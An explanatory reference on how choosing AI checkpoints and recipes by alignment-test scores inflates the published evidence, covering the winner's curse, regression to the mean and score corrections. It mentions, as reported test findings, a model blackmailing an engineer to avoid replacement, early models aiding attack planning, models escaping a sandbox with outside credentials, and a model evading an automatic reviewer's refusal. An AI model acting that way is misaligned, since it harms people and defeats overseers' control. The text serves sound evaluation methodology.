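# Selecting AI Models by Their Alignment Scores: How Choosing Checkpoints and Training Recipes Inflates the Evidence

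## How alignment tests are used to choose a model

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one fragment at a time by predicting what comes next. Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI build these models into chatbots and agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision. Before a company releases a model, it tests whether the model behaves as intended, for example by refusing to help plan a crime or admitting that it did not finish a task. Researchers call a model that behaves as intended *aligned* and the tests *alignment evaluations*. Developers publish the results in a system card or model card, a document that accompanies the release.

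Developers also run these evaluations on unfinished versions of a model and use the results to decide which version to keep and how to train the next one. This reference is about that use of the tests, called selection here, and its effect on the published evidence.

### How developers produce a model

Training starts with *pretraining*. The developer takes a network whose parameters (the billions of numbers that determine its output) are random, runs it on an enormous body of text, and adjusts the parameters after each batch to make the fragment that actually came next slightly more probable. The result is a base model, which can continue almost any text. Microsoft AI (2026) writes in its report on the MAI-Thinking-1 model that this stage gives a model broad predictive competence and knowledge but leaves its behaviour unspecified. A base model given a question may answer it or produce more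 questions, since both patterns occur in the text.

*Post-training* turns the base model into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer continues the prediction training on a much smaller set of examples that show the desired behaviour. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own replies, each reply receives a numerical reward, and training makes high-reward replies more probable. The reward can come from people who compare replies, another model that checks replies against written principles, or an automatic test such as whether a program runs. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) describes a typical order: pretraining, a "mid-training" stage to improve specific knowledge and capabilities, then supervised fine-tuning combined with reinforcement learning on human and synthetic reward signals.

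During training, the developer saves the model's parameters at intervals. Each saved state, called a *checkpoint* or *snapshot*, is a complete model that the developer can test or release. The intervals can be as short as one update, as in the reinforcement learning stage of *PragReST* (2026), a paper on teaching models to understand implied meaning. The last checkpoint is not always the best one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 reports that some snapshots did better on tests of dangerous weapons knowledge and others on cyberattack tests.

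A *recipe* is everything that determines a training run: the data mixture, the reward signals, the hyperparameters (settings such as how far each update moves the parameters), and the order and length of the stages. Recipes affect alignment from pretraining onward. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) found that discussion of misaligned AIs in the pretraining data made the final model less aligned, while extra synthetic examples of AIs behaving well in high-stakes situations made it more aligned. These effects persisted through post-training. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 reports that early versions of Opus 4 readily took actions such as planning terrorist attacks when instructed to. Anthropic largely removed the problem over several rounds of changes to training, one of which restored a dataset it had left out by accident.

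In what follows, a *candidate* is any checkpoint, or any result of a recipe, that the developer could have chosen.

### What an alignment evaluation consists of

An alignment evaluation begins with scenarios, which are situations written out in text, often with simulated tools, that give the model an opportunity to misbehave. In one of Anthropic's scenarios, Claude Opus 4 works as an assistant at a fictional company and receives emails implying that a new system will soon replace it and that the engineer in charge of replacing it is having an affair. The testers counted how often the model threatened to reveal the affair. It did so in 84% of rollouts (complete runs through the scenario), even when the emails described the replacement as more capable and as sharing its values.

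Testers need to count outcomes over repeated runs because a model's output is partly random. The model assigns probabilities to the possible next pieces of text and the software draws one of them, so the same scenario can end well in one run and badly in another.

To label thousands of rollouts, developers usually use a *judge model*, a language model with instructions on what to flag. Anthropic's broadest test of this kind also uses a second helper model. According to *Automated Behavioral Audit*, a third-party summary of the method, an investigator model plays the user and the tools in about 1,150 handwritten scenarios, over 2,300 sessions, and a separate judge model scores the tested model's conduct on roughly 30 dimensions. The judge introduces errors of its own. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critical reading on the forum LessWrong, objects that Anthropic's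 evaluators come largely from the same model family as the model they evaluate, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. Adding scenarios would not remove errors caused by such assumptions.

Finally, the labels are turned into a *score*, which in this reference is the percentage of scenarios without flagged behaviour, so higher is better. The *failure rate* is 100 minus the score, and developers publish either figure. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports a test in which Anthropic put its models into a deliberately weakened sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment) and gave them tasks that mostly required escaping it. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of more than 1,800 scenarios, which is a score of 96.9. The older Mythos 5 did so in 39%.

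A model's score depends on the test settings. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical account of reinforcement learning in post-training, describes a 14-billion-parameter model that scored 16.7 points higher than its base version when the software always picked the most probable next fragment. With its thinking mode switched on, the same model scored 23.6 points lower than the base version. A fair comparison of candidates therefore has to hold the settings fixed, and the developer also chooses those settings.

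### Training on a test, choosing by a test, measuring with a test

The crudest way to use an evaluation is to train on it. If the training data includes the test scenarios, or graded replies to them, training fits the model to those scenarios, and a high score may reflect little more than memory. Developers know this danger well and check their training data for it. Microsoft AI, for example, removes common machine-learning test material.

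In selection, the developer runs each candidate through the evaluation and keeps one with a good result, without changing the training data. The items whose results influence which candidate the developer keeps form the *selection set*. *PragReST* reports generating new questions, separate from those used in training, scoring every checkpoint on the same questions and keeping the one with the highest accuracy. Its published results come from four other benchmarks that shared no items with the selection set.

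Those four benchmarks were used for final measurement. A developer who wants an undistorted score runs the chosen model on a *held-out set* of items whose results haven't influenced any choice. *Beyond Unsafe Detection* (2026), a paper on locating unsafe passages in long conversations, keeps its held-out test set separate from training, checkpoint selection, and the calibration of its detector's alarm threshold.

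Test items described as "held-out" have often been kept out of training but may still have been used to choose the model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test of resistance to jailbreaks (prompts written to trick a model into breaking its rules) in which half the prompts come from a held-out attacker, a model that OpenAI did not use to generate training data. This keeps those prompts out of training, but if a developer compared five checkpoints on such prompts and kept the best, the prompts would still be a selection set. Another test, of whether a model respects an automatic reviewer's refusal, has a stronger safeguard because OpenAI built it after Astra had completed training, so its results cannot have shaped the training run.

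Selection is easy to overlook because it doesn't change the training data. If a developer has three checkpoints that score 94, 95 and 97 on an alignment test and releases the one that scored 97, the test has determined which checkpoint reaches the public. But no test scenarios entered the training data, so a search for leaked test items would find none, and the released model's parameters are the same as they would have been without the test.

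The same happens, less visibly, with training recipes. A developer sees a bad result, adds training data to correct that general kind of failure, trains again and keeps the new version if the result improves. According to a passage quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI adjusted the refusal boundaries of its two GPT-6.2 models after it observed regressions in jailbreak resistance. This is reasonable, since finding and repairing faults is the main reason to test. But a test that has guided the repair is a weaker independent check on the repaired model.

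*Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) calls choosing a checkpoint on the evaluation set "train-on-test". Both selecting and training on the test inflate the score, but selection can carry over much less information from the test. Training can adjust billions of parameters to individual test items, while a single choice among 16 checkpoints can transmit at most four bits, because four yes-or-no answers are enough to identify one of 16.

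### Sampling error and the running example

Choosing a model by its score can mislead more when the scores are noisier. The example throughout this reference is an evaluation with 400 scenarios and a model with a true failure rate of 5%, meaning that the judge would flag one rollout in twenty over unlimited new scenarios of the same kind. The model's *true score* is therefore 95. These numbers are invented but typical. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the automatic reviewer's refusal in 5% of rollouts at maximum reasoning effort, and Anthropic's published tests for the Claude 4 models range from 50 coding problems to tens of thousands of prompts.

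With 400 scenarios the expected number of failures is 20, but any particular run may produce 16 or 25, just as 20 coin tosses seldom give exactly ten heads. The *standard error* is the typical size of this deviation. For a percentage it follows from two quantities, the true failure rate *p* and the number of scenarios *n*:

standard error = √( *p* × (1 − *p*) / *n* )

The standard error here is √(0.05 × 0.95 / 400) = 0.0109, or about 1.1 percentage points. That is a little over four failures more or fewer than the expected 20. About 95% of runs give a score within two standard errors of the true score, so a model whose true score is 95 will usually score between about 93 and 97. The same model can score near 93 on one run and near 97 on another.

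Because *n* stands under a square root, precision is expensive. Halving the error takes four times as many scenarios:

| Scenarios | Expected failures at 5% | Standard error (points) | Range of about 95% of scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 2.2 | 90.7–99.3 |
| 400 | 20 | 1.1 | 92.9–97.1 |
| 1,600 | 80 | 0.5 | 93.9–96.1 |
| 10,000 | 500 | 0.2 | 94.6–95.4 |

The sampling error in a test score depends on the failure rate as well as the number of items, and it is largest when the rate is near 50%. *What Broke & Why* gives margins of ±16 points for a test of 36 items and ±4.4 points for one of 500, which match two standard errors for a score near 50%. It warns that too small a test ranks checkpoints in the wrong order as well as making them harder to tell apart. Alignment tests with low failure rates have smaller errors in percentage points, but the differences that developers want to detect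 are smaller too.

In the sandbox test, Mythos 5.2 failed 3.1% of 1,800 scenarios, for which the formula gives a standard error of about 0.4 points. Help Net Security reports a failure rate of 3.3% for another Claude model, Opus 5.5. The 0.2-point gap between the two models is well within the noise, so it is not a sound basis for ranking them. The gap between 3.1% and 39% is far too large to be noise. Developers apply the same reasoning. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 describes that model's election integrity results as slightly below its predecessor's but within the margin of error.

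The formula assumes that the scenarios are independent. If the 400 scenarios were 100 originals in four languages, a model that failed one version would probably fail its translations, and the effective sample size would be between 100 and 400. The formula also covers only random sampling error, so it doesn't account for a judge that is consistently too lenient.

That luck alone can make one of two equally good checkpoints look better. If two checkpoints both have a true score of 95 and their errors are independent, they will tie on 400 scenarios only about one time in fifteen. Otherwise one will score higher, and a developer who selects by score will keep it.

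### The two questions

The inflation of a chosen model's score is its score on the selection set minus its true score, in percentage points. It arises because the best-scoring of several noisily measured candidates tends to be overrated, an effect known as the winner's curse. *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) estimates it by splitting a pool of items into halves, picking a checkpoint by its results on one half, and scoring that checkpoint on both. It calls the advantage on the half used for picking "same-item optimism". This advantage need not be large. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* ran a similar check with 200 random splits of its evaluation prompts, and the rates on the unseen halves matched the published rates in all seven of its settings. Researchers therefore need to calculate and measure the inflation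 rather than assume its size.

A score inflated by only half a point could still be poor evidence of a model's alignment if the selected model suits the tests without being safer elsewhere. This matters because Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists the company's alignment assessment among the grounds for judging that its models are unlikely to have severe and pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed.

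*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a series of notes on the Alignment Forum, argues that a developer who tests many snapshots, steers training by the results and stops once enough tests pass will by construction release a model that mostly passes. It concludes that passing is then no longer clear evidence of alignment. However, the steering may have done what the developer wanted, as it seems to have done when Anthropic put the missing dataset back.

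## Why the best-scoring candidate is overrated

The winner's curse arises because a candidate is more likely to come first if sampling error happened to raise its score. The winner's score is therefore too high on average, even if every measurement was unbiased.

### Sixteen equal checkpoints

The effect is easiest to calculate when all candidates are equally good. Suppose a developer runs 16 checkpoints through the evaluation from the running example, with 400 fresh scenarios for each, and every checkpoint has a true failure rate of 5%. Each score then typically differs from the true value of 95 by about 1.1 points. The winner is overrated unless every checkpoint fails at least the expected 20 times. A single checkpoint has about a 50% chance of failing that often, but the chance that all 16 do is less than 1 in 20,000.

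The size of the overrating follows from writing each measured score as

measured score = true score + standard error × *Z*

where *Z* is a draw from the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The true score and the standard error are the same for all candidates, so the highest measured score belongs to the candidate with the largest *Z*. Averaging over many repetitions gives

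inflation ≈ standard error × expected maximum of *K* standard normal draws

where *K* is the number of candidates. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give the expected maximum as 1.03 for four draws and 1.77 for 16. With 16 checkpoints the inflation is 1.77 × 1.09, or about 1.9 points. The winner's measured failure rate will be near 3.1%, while unlimited new scenarios would still show 5%.

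This formula is approximate because it replaces a whole number of failures with a smooth curve. The exact calculation uses the binomial distribution, which gives the probability of each possible number of failures in 400 independent scenarios. The best of 16 checkpoints has more than *k* failures only if all 16 do, so the probability of this is the single-checkpoint probability raised to the 16th power. Adding these probabilities over all values of *k* gives the best checkpoint's expected number of failures, which is 12.7, or 3.2%, compared with 12.3 from the formula.

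| Equal candidates | Expected maximum | Winner's failure rate, formula | Winner's failure rate, exact | True failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 5.0% | 5.0% | 5% |
| 2 | 0.56 | 4.4% | 4.4% | 5% |
| 4 | 1.03 | 3.9% | 3.9% | 5% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 3.3% | 3.4% | 5% |
| 16 | 1.77 | 3.1% | 3.2% | 5% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 2.3% | 2.5% | 5% |

The formula slightly exaggerates the effect when there are many candidates. Failure counts cannot fall below zero, so they can be further above the average than below it.

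Selection inflates the winner's score by less than two points out of 100, but the winner appears to fail more than a third less often than it really does, and readers of a system card compare failure rates. A single checkpoint has 13 failures or fewer in about 6% of runs, so a reader who sees 13 failures might reasonably conclude that the true rate is below 5%. But at least one of 16 equally good checkpoints does that well about 64% of the time.

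In this example, the developer loses nothing by releasing the winner, since the other 15 checkpoints are no better, but the developer would be wrong to believe its score.

### When failures are rare

The bell-curve formula breaks down when the behaviour under test is rare. Suppose 16 candidates each have a true failure rate of 0.5%, so that each fails two of 400 scenarios on average. The standard error is 0.35 percentage points, and the formula predicts that the winner will show a failure rate of about −0.1%, which is impossible.

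Each checkpoint has a 0.995 probability of passing a single scenario, so it passes all 400 with probability 0.995⁴⁰⁰, or about 13.5%. The probability that none of the 16 checkpoints passes all 400 is (1 − 0.135)¹⁶, or about 10%. So at least one checkpoint shows no failures about 90% of the time, and a developer who picks the checkpoint with the fewest failures will usually have a perfect result to publish.

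Here the inflation can never exceed half a point, because the true score is already 99.5. The published claim is still much weaker than it looks. If a developer tests one checkpoint once and finds no failures in 400 scenarios, a true failure rate above about 0.75% is hard to believe, because a model with such a rate would get a clean result less than 5% of the time. If the clean result is the best of 16 checkpoints with the same true failure rate, the same reasoning rules out only rates above about 1.4%. A reader who doesn't know about the other 15 checkpoints will think the test was nearly twice as strict as it was.

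### The general result, and where it came from

The winner's curse doesn't require candidates to be exactly equal, and they seldom are. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that decision makers who estimate the value of several options and choose the one with the highest estimate should expect to be disappointed on average. They called this the *optimizer's curse*. The result requires only that the estimates be unbiased, meaning that each option's estimate would be right on average over many repeated measurements.

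Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a proof that fits on one line. Call the candidate with the best measured score W and the candidate with the best true score B. Then

measured(W) − true(W) ≥ measured(W) − true(B) ≥ measured(B) − true(B)

The first step holds because B's true score is at least as high as W's, and the second because W's measured score is at least as high as B's. B was fixed before anyone ran a test, so its error averages zero. W's inflation, on the left, therefore averages zero or more. The proof doesn't assume a bell curve or independent errors, and it holds for any number of candidates, but it doesn't determine how large the inflation is.

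The idea predates its use in decision analysis. Ed Capen told AAPG Explorer, a magazine for petroleum geologists, that in the early 1960s his employer, Atlantic Refining, won nearly every tract it bid on at one sale of drilling rights in the Gulf of Mexico. It had overbid, and its budget suffered for a couple of years. Capen, Clapp and Campbell explained the problem in a 1971 paper that introduced the term "winner's curse". Companies bidding on the same tract each estimate its value, some too high and some too low, and the company with the highest estimate tends to win. *On Competitive Bidding*, a later mathematical treatment, restates their hypothesis that a company's estimates can be right on average for all the tracts it bids on and still be too high for the ones it wins. It found that the hypothesis holds well beyond oil auctions.

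The engineers also saw that the winner's curse gets worse with more competitors. Thaler (1988) quotes their remark that a bidder who has beaten two or three others may feel fine, but one who has beaten 50 should feel "ill". Capen's company responded by bidding only about 30% of its own estimate.

In an auction, many bidders estimate the value of one object, whereas a developer estimates the alignment of many candidates. The same math applies to both because the highest of several noisy estimates wins.

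### What makes the inflation larger or smaller

The inflation grows slowly as candidates are added, because extra draws seldom beat a maximum that is already high. In the table above, going from 2 to 16 equal candidates adds 1.2 standard errors, and going from 16 to 100 adds only about 0.7 more. Hu and Tang warn against a common shortcut for the expected maximum, the square root of 2 ln *K*, which is accurate only when *K* is large. For four candidates, it gives 1.67 instead of 1.03.

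Testing on more scenarios reduces the inflation by reducing the standard error. If the candidates are equally good, the inflation is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of scenarios. With 16 candidates that all have a true failure rate of 5%, the best-scoring one would show a rate of about 4.0% on 1,600 scenarios and about 4.6% on 10,000. If the candidates really differ, the inflation falls faster, because a more precise test also makes it more likely that the best-scoring candidate is actually the best.

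Hu and Tang measured this inflation in systems that improve themselves. A language model wrote four new versions of its own instructions, and the software scored each on a small set of items and adopted the best one if it beat the current version. Over 72 adoptions in the first round, when the selection set was still unused, the apparent gain exceeded the gain on 600 held-out items by an average of 9.1 points with 16 selection items, 3.2 with 64 and 0.1 with 256. Hu and Tang's statistical model, using assumptions about typical gains from a separate pilot, predicted 9.0, 3.8 and 1.3.

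The agreement holds only on average. In one setting with 16 items, the model predicted 7.0 points but the actual figure was 12.9. Each setting contributed only four to six adoptions. The tests also measured ability, such as sorting bank customers' questions by topic, so they support the statistics but don't show how large the effect is in alignment testing.

The inflation shrinks when candidates answer alike. Developers normally run every checkpoint on the same scenarios. If that set happens to be easy, all the scores rise together, and the shared luck has no influence on which checkpoint comes first. Only the luck that belongs to an individual checkpoint can do that. For equal candidates whose errors have a correlation of ρ (0 if they are unrelated, 1 if they are identical), the formula becomes

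inflation ≈ standard error × √(1 − ρ) × expected maximum

In the running example with 16 checkpoints, a correlation of 0.5 lowers the inflation from 1.9 points to about 1.4, and a correlation of 0.75 halves it.

Smith and Winkler illustrate the extreme case with two equally good options, each with an estimate that is equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, and the decision maker picks that option. If the errors are identical, both estimates are too high half the time and too low the other half, so the chosen estimate is right on average.

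Checkpoints saved a few updates apart will probably give many of the same answers, so their errors should correlate strongly. Results from different recipes have less in common. Hu and Tang found that 44% to 60% of the noise variance in a measured gain was specific to each rewrite. All the rewrites in a round shared the rest, because the software compared them with the same current version on the same items. Sixteen neighbouring checkpoints may therefore produce much less inflation than the formula for independent errors suggests.

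### Measurements on public leaderboards

Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated the winner's curse on 14 benchmarks that publicly rank language models. The benchmarks test capabilities such as programming and customer service, not alignment, and they compare finished systems from different organisations.

Their correction uses *resampling*, which imitates the effect of drawing a new test by drawing repeatedly from the old one. SWE-bench Verified, for example, consists of 500 real software problems, and a system's score is the percentage it solves. The procedure works as follows:

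1. Draw 268 of the 500 problems at random, allowing repeats, and keep every system's result on each drawn problem.
2. Rank the systems on the drawn problems alone and find the leader.
3. Record how far the leader's score on the drawn problems exceeds its score on all 500.
4. Repeat this 5,000 times, average the excess, and multiply it by √(268/500), because a smaller test is noisier than the full one.

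The result is an estimate of how much the leader's score is inflated, which can be subtracted from that score. Keeping all the systems' results together preserves the similarity between their answers. Each resample contains fewer items than the original test because resampling treats the gaps in the published scores as real, although some of them are due to luck. With 500 items per resample, those gaps would decide the ranking too often, and the estimated inflation would be too small. Drawing fewer items makes the noise larger relative to the gaps, so close competitors change places more often.

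In the February 2026 snapshot of SWE-bench Verified, which covered 173 systems, two systems tied for first at 79.2%. The correction lowered both to 78.3%. Because the two shared first and second place, their 0.9-point adjustment is the average for those places. The adjustment for first place alone was 1.12 points. During 2025 the top score rose 13 times, and seven of those rises were smaller than 0.9 points. Xu and colleagues also estimated each system's plausible range of ranks and found 13 systems at the top that the test could not clearly separate.

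Across the 14 benchmarks the adjustment to the top score ran from 0.09 to 3.86 points and exceeded one point in seven of them. Test size explains much of the spread:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Systems | Top score | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench, instruction following | 50 | 81 | 86.78 | 82.93 |
| Tau2, airline customer service | 50 | 7 | 69.00 | 65.93 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 300 | 14 | 72.67 | 71.17 |
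| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 173 | 79.20 | 78.30 |
| WildBench | 988 | 63 | 79.81 | 79.71 |

The airline test needed a three-point adjustment with seven competitors, while SWE-bench Verified needed less than a third of that with 173. For close competitors, Xu and colleagues estimate that halving the inflation takes four times as many tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, about 630 tasks would reduce the inflation to one point, and about 10,000 would reduce it to a quarter of a point.

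These adjustments are estimates, so the researchers checked them in two ways. In the split-half check, they randomly divided each benchmark's tasks into two halves and repeated this 200 times. Each time, they found the leader on one half and scored the same system on the other, where luck on the first half could not affect its score. Averaged over the 14 benchmarks, the leader's score differed between the halves by 2.38 points, and the correction reduced this to 0.73. On SWE-bench Verified, the difference fell from 1.96 points to 0.18. The 2.38-point average overstates the inflation of published scores because half a benchmark is noisier than a whole one.

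The second check used simulated benchmarks modelled on SWE-bench Verified, in which the researchers knew every system's true score. The correction cut the leader's average overrating from 1.41 points to 0.21. A single corrected score was still typically off by about 1.5 points, down from about 2, because a finite test can't measure a system's true score exactly.

The correction can also subtract too much. In a simulated contest between a system that solves half of 500 tasks and one that solves 60%, the true inflation is under 0.01 points, yet the correction takes off about 0.18. *Valuing Winners* (2026) compared several methods of this kind and reports that resampling often does well when the options differ moderately. When the options are very similar, cross-fitting does best, which uses some of the data to choose and the rest to estimate. Neighbouring checkpoints are likely to be very similar,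 so developers correcting an alignment score may do better by splitting the scenarios this way.

The leaderboard figures don't apply directly to alignment tests. An alignment score of 95 has a smaller standard error than a capability score of 79 on the same number of items. A developer's checkpoints are probably closer in true quality than rival companies' products, which increases the inflation. They probably also give more similar answers, which reduces it.

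### Cases that test the definition

The winner's curse arises only when the scores influence which candidate is chosen. Suppose a developer tests 16 checkpoints for alignment but releases the last one because training ended there. The alignment scores had no influence on this choice, so the error in the released checkpoint's score averages zero, however many others the developer tested. That score may happen to be the highest of the 16 through luck, but this is ordinary sampling error because the developer didn't select for it.

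In practice, the developer would probably not release the last checkpoint if its alignment score were terrible, so the score still has some influence, but the effect can be very small. If the developer in the running example rejects any checkpoint that scores below 93 and otherwise ignores the score, the checkpoints that pass are overrated by less than 0.1 points on average.

Choosing between very different candidates also produces almost no inflation. Xu and colleagues calculated the effect for pairs of models on 500 tasks. When the models' true success rates are 50% and 50.5%, the winner's score is too high by 1.25 points on average, and the worse model wins about 43% of the time. When the rates are 50% and 60%, the inflation is 0.008 points, because the better model nearly always wins, whether its score happens to be lucky or unlucky.

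Between these extremes, the inflation fades more slowly than one might expect. Smith and Winkler calculated it for three options whose true values are evenly spaced. Their original figures were wrong because of an error in the simulation, and Smith and Winkler (2007), in a *Correction to* the paper, replaced them:

| Gap between neighbouring options (standard errors) | Inflation of the winner (standard errors) | Probability of choosing the best |
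|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

The original paper gave 0.22 for a gap of one standard error and 0.05 for a gap of two. In the running example, a gap of one standard error means three checkpoints with true failure rates of about 3.9%, 5.0% and 6.1%. The developer will pick the best of them nearly three times in four, and the winner's score will still be too favorable by about 0.6 points.

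The hardest case is a developer who selects a checkpoint by one test and publishes its score on another that correlates with the first. Suppose the developer keeps the checkpoint that scores best on an honesty test and then reports its score on a test of obedience to safety instructions. More honest checkpoints may also be more obedient, so the chosen one may do well on both. This correlation alone doesn't inflate the obedience score. If the second test uses separate scenarios and separate runs, its errors are unrelated to those that influenced the choice, so the published score is a fair measure of the checkpoint's obedience.

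Inflation arises only if the *errors* of the two tests correlate. This can happen if both scores come from the same conversations, as in Anthropic's behavioural audit, where one judge model scores about 30 aspects of each session. A checkpoint that happened to behave well in a few difficult sessions will get better marks on several aspects at once. If the errors have a correlation of *r* and the candidates are equally good, the second score takes on a proportional share of the inflation:

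inflation of the published score ≈ *r* × its standard error × expected maximum

With 16 checkpoints, 400 scenarios and a correlation of 0.5, the published obedience score would be about one point too high, even though nobody looked at it when choosing the checkpoint. Running the chosen checkpoint again on the same scenarios would only partly solve this, because it would correct for lucky random outputs but not for scenarios that happened to suit that checkpoint.

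## What happens when the chosen model is tested again

A developer who runs the chosen checkpoint on new scenarios will usually see a lower score than the one it was selected for. Statisticians call this *regression to the mean*, the tendency of an extreme measurement to be less extreme when repeated. It happens even if the model, the judge and the kind of scenario stay the same. Likewise, a checkpoint with a very bad score will usually score better next time.

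### From heredity to test scores

The term comes from the study of heredity. Francis Galton, in *Regression towards Mediocrity in Hereditary Stature* (1886), compared the heights of 928 adult children with the average height of their parents, after multiplying every woman's height by 1.08 to make it comparable with a man's. The population average was 68¼ inches. The children's heights deviated from it, on average, by two-thirds as much as their parents' did, so parents three inches above the average had children about two inches above it. Short parents also had children who were short, but less so.

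Galton explained the effect by saying that a child also inherits from remote ancestors, whose average height is ordinary, and that this dilutes the parents' contribution. But he also read his table in the other direction and found that the parents of an unusually tall man were only a third as far from the average as their son was. (The fractions differ because the average of two parents varies less than one person's height.) Children can't affect how tall their parents grew, so the effect doesn't need a cause that acts from one generation to the next. It appears whenever two measurements are imperfectly related and someone selects the extreme cases of one.

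Galton wrote that an exceptional man is more often the somewhat exceptional son of ordinary parents than the average son of exceptional ones, because ordinary parents are so much more numerous. Similarly, if most checkpoints are ordinary, one with a very high score is more likely to be a fairly good checkpoint that got lucky than an excellent one with average luck.

The winner's curse is the error in the chosen model's score, and it exists whether or not anyone tests the model again. Regression to the mean is the drop in score when someone does. If the second test uses fresh scenarios, the error and the drop are the same size on average, because the error in the second score averages zero. They can differ in any single case. If a model with a true score of 95 wins with a 97, the error is two points, but its next score may be 94 or 96, a drop of three points or one.

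### How much of a lead is real

How far a score will regress depends on the *reliability* of the test, which is the share of the variation among measured scores that reflects real differences between candidates. Variation here means the variance, the square of the standard deviation:

reliability = variance of true scores / (variance of true scores + standard error²)

If the true scores and the errors both roughly follow bell curves, the best estimate of a candidate's true score is

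best estimate = group mean + reliability × (measured score − group mean)

Statisticians call this *shrinkage*, because it shrinks every candidate's lead or deficit towards the average of the group.

Suppose the 16 checkpoints in the running example now have different true scores, with a mean of 95 and a standard deviation of 0.8 points. The standard error on 400 scenarios is 1.09 points. The reliability, which is the share of the variation in measured scores that comes from true differences between the checkpoints, is then 0.64 / (0.64 + 1.19), or about 0.35.

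The measured scores have a standard deviation of √1.83, or about 1.35 points, and the best of 16 draws lies 1.77 standard deviations above the average. The winner's measured score is therefore about 2.4 points above the group's average, but only about 0.8 of those points (0.35 × 2.4) reflect a true difference. Its measured score will be near 97.4 and its true score near 95.8. On a second test, the unchanged model's failure rate will rise, on average, from 2.6% to 4.2%.

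| Scenarios per checkpoint | Reliability | Winner's measured lead | Real part of the lead | Average drop on retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.21 | 3.1 | 0.7 | 2.4 |
| 400 | 0.35 | 2.4 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| 1,600 | 0.68 | 1.7 | 1.2 | 0.5 |
| 10,000 | 0.93 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 0.1 |

More scenarios make the winner's lead look smaller, but more of it is real.

If every checkpoint was given the same test, shrinkage doesn't change their order, and the top scorer remains the best choice. The order can change when the tests differ in size. Suppose the average score is 95, and one checkpoint scored 97.0 on 400 scenarios while another scored 96.8 on 1,600. Multiplying the first checkpoint's lead over the average by 0.35 gives an adjusted score of 95.7, and multiplying the second's by 0.68 gives 96.2, so the checkpoint with the lower original score is the better choice.

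Reliability also depends on which candidates the developer is comparing. If the developer used the same 400 scenarios to compare very different recipes, with true scores spread by three points, the reliability would be 0.88 and most of the winner's lead would remain on a retest. A developer therefore can't apply a reliability figure from a comparison of recipes to neighbouring checkpoints.

The developer can't observe the true scores, so it must estimate their variance by subtracting the expected noise variance from the variance of the measured scores. With 16 candidates this estimate is very imprecise, because the variance of the measured scores will typically be off by about 0.67, while the variance of the true scores in the example is only 0.64. The estimated reliability could easily come out at zero or above a half.

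Hu and Tang tested shrinkage in their self-improvement loops, where they could also score every candidate on separate items. With 16 items in the selection set, between 1% and 51% of the winner's lead over its round's average remained on the separate items. They estimated reliability from each run's logs and shrank the winners' leads accordingly. The average lead was then within 0.6 points of the one on the separate items, compared with an error of 5.0 points without shrinkage. Reliability estimates from single runs were still uncertain by 0.12 to 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1.

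The bell-curve formula overestimated reliability in settings where a few candidates were far worse than the rest. Such candidates widen the spread of true scores, which raises the calculated reliability, but they don't make the good candidates easier to tell apart. The same could happen with checkpoints if one had a training fault.

### Reading a drop

When the released model in the running example is tested again, regression to the mean alone lowers its score from 97.4 to 95.8 on average. The second score will match or beat the first only about one time in ten. A developer that sees this drop may suspect that somebody changed the model, that the original scenarios leaked into the training data, or that the model recognised the first test and behaved better because of it, even though regression is enough to explain the drop.

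The same mistake can make a harmless change look harmful. Suppose the developer picks the top-scoring model, makes a final adjustment to speed it up, and tests it again. The score will probably fall, and the developer will blame the adjustment.

Retesting all 16 checkpoints is more informative than retesting only the winner. Galton called his law of regression "even-handed" because it reduces exceptional weaknesses as well as exceptional gifts. If regression alone explains the winner's lower score, the top checkpoints will fall, the bottom ones will rise, and the group average will stay about the same. If nearly every checkpoint scores lower, the new scenarios are probably harder, or the old ones were compromised. This check can miss a leak that affected only one recipe.

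The size of the drop also helps identify its cause. With 10,000 scenarios per checkpoint, regression to the mean accounts for only about 0.1 points, so a fall of 1.6 points would need another explanation.

A lower score on more scenarios of the same kind is weak evidence that the model recognised the first test, since it would probably recognise the second as well. For the same reason, a score that doesn't drop doesn't rule out test recognition.

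### Repairs that get too much credit

Regression to the mean matters most when developers repair models, because they usually start a repair after seeing a bad score. If a snapshot with a true failure rate of 5% happens to fail about 30 of 400 scenarios (7.4%), its measured failure rate will fall by about a third on average on the next test, back to 5%, even if the developer does nothing.

Any one test has about a 2% chance of producing a result this bad. But a developer that tracks 30 behaviours, each with a true failure rate of 5% and independent errors, has a 44% chance of seeing at least one such result. If it then adds training data that has no effect, the next test of that behaviour will still show fewer failures about 98% of the time.

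The developer usually doesn't know the snapshot's true failure rate. If the snapshot comes from the group with a reliability of 0.35 and has a measured rate of 7.4%, the best estimate of its true rate is 5.8%. The estimate isn't lower because a bad score is some evidence of a bad model. Even so, the measured rate would drop by more than a fifth on a retest, on average, without any repair.

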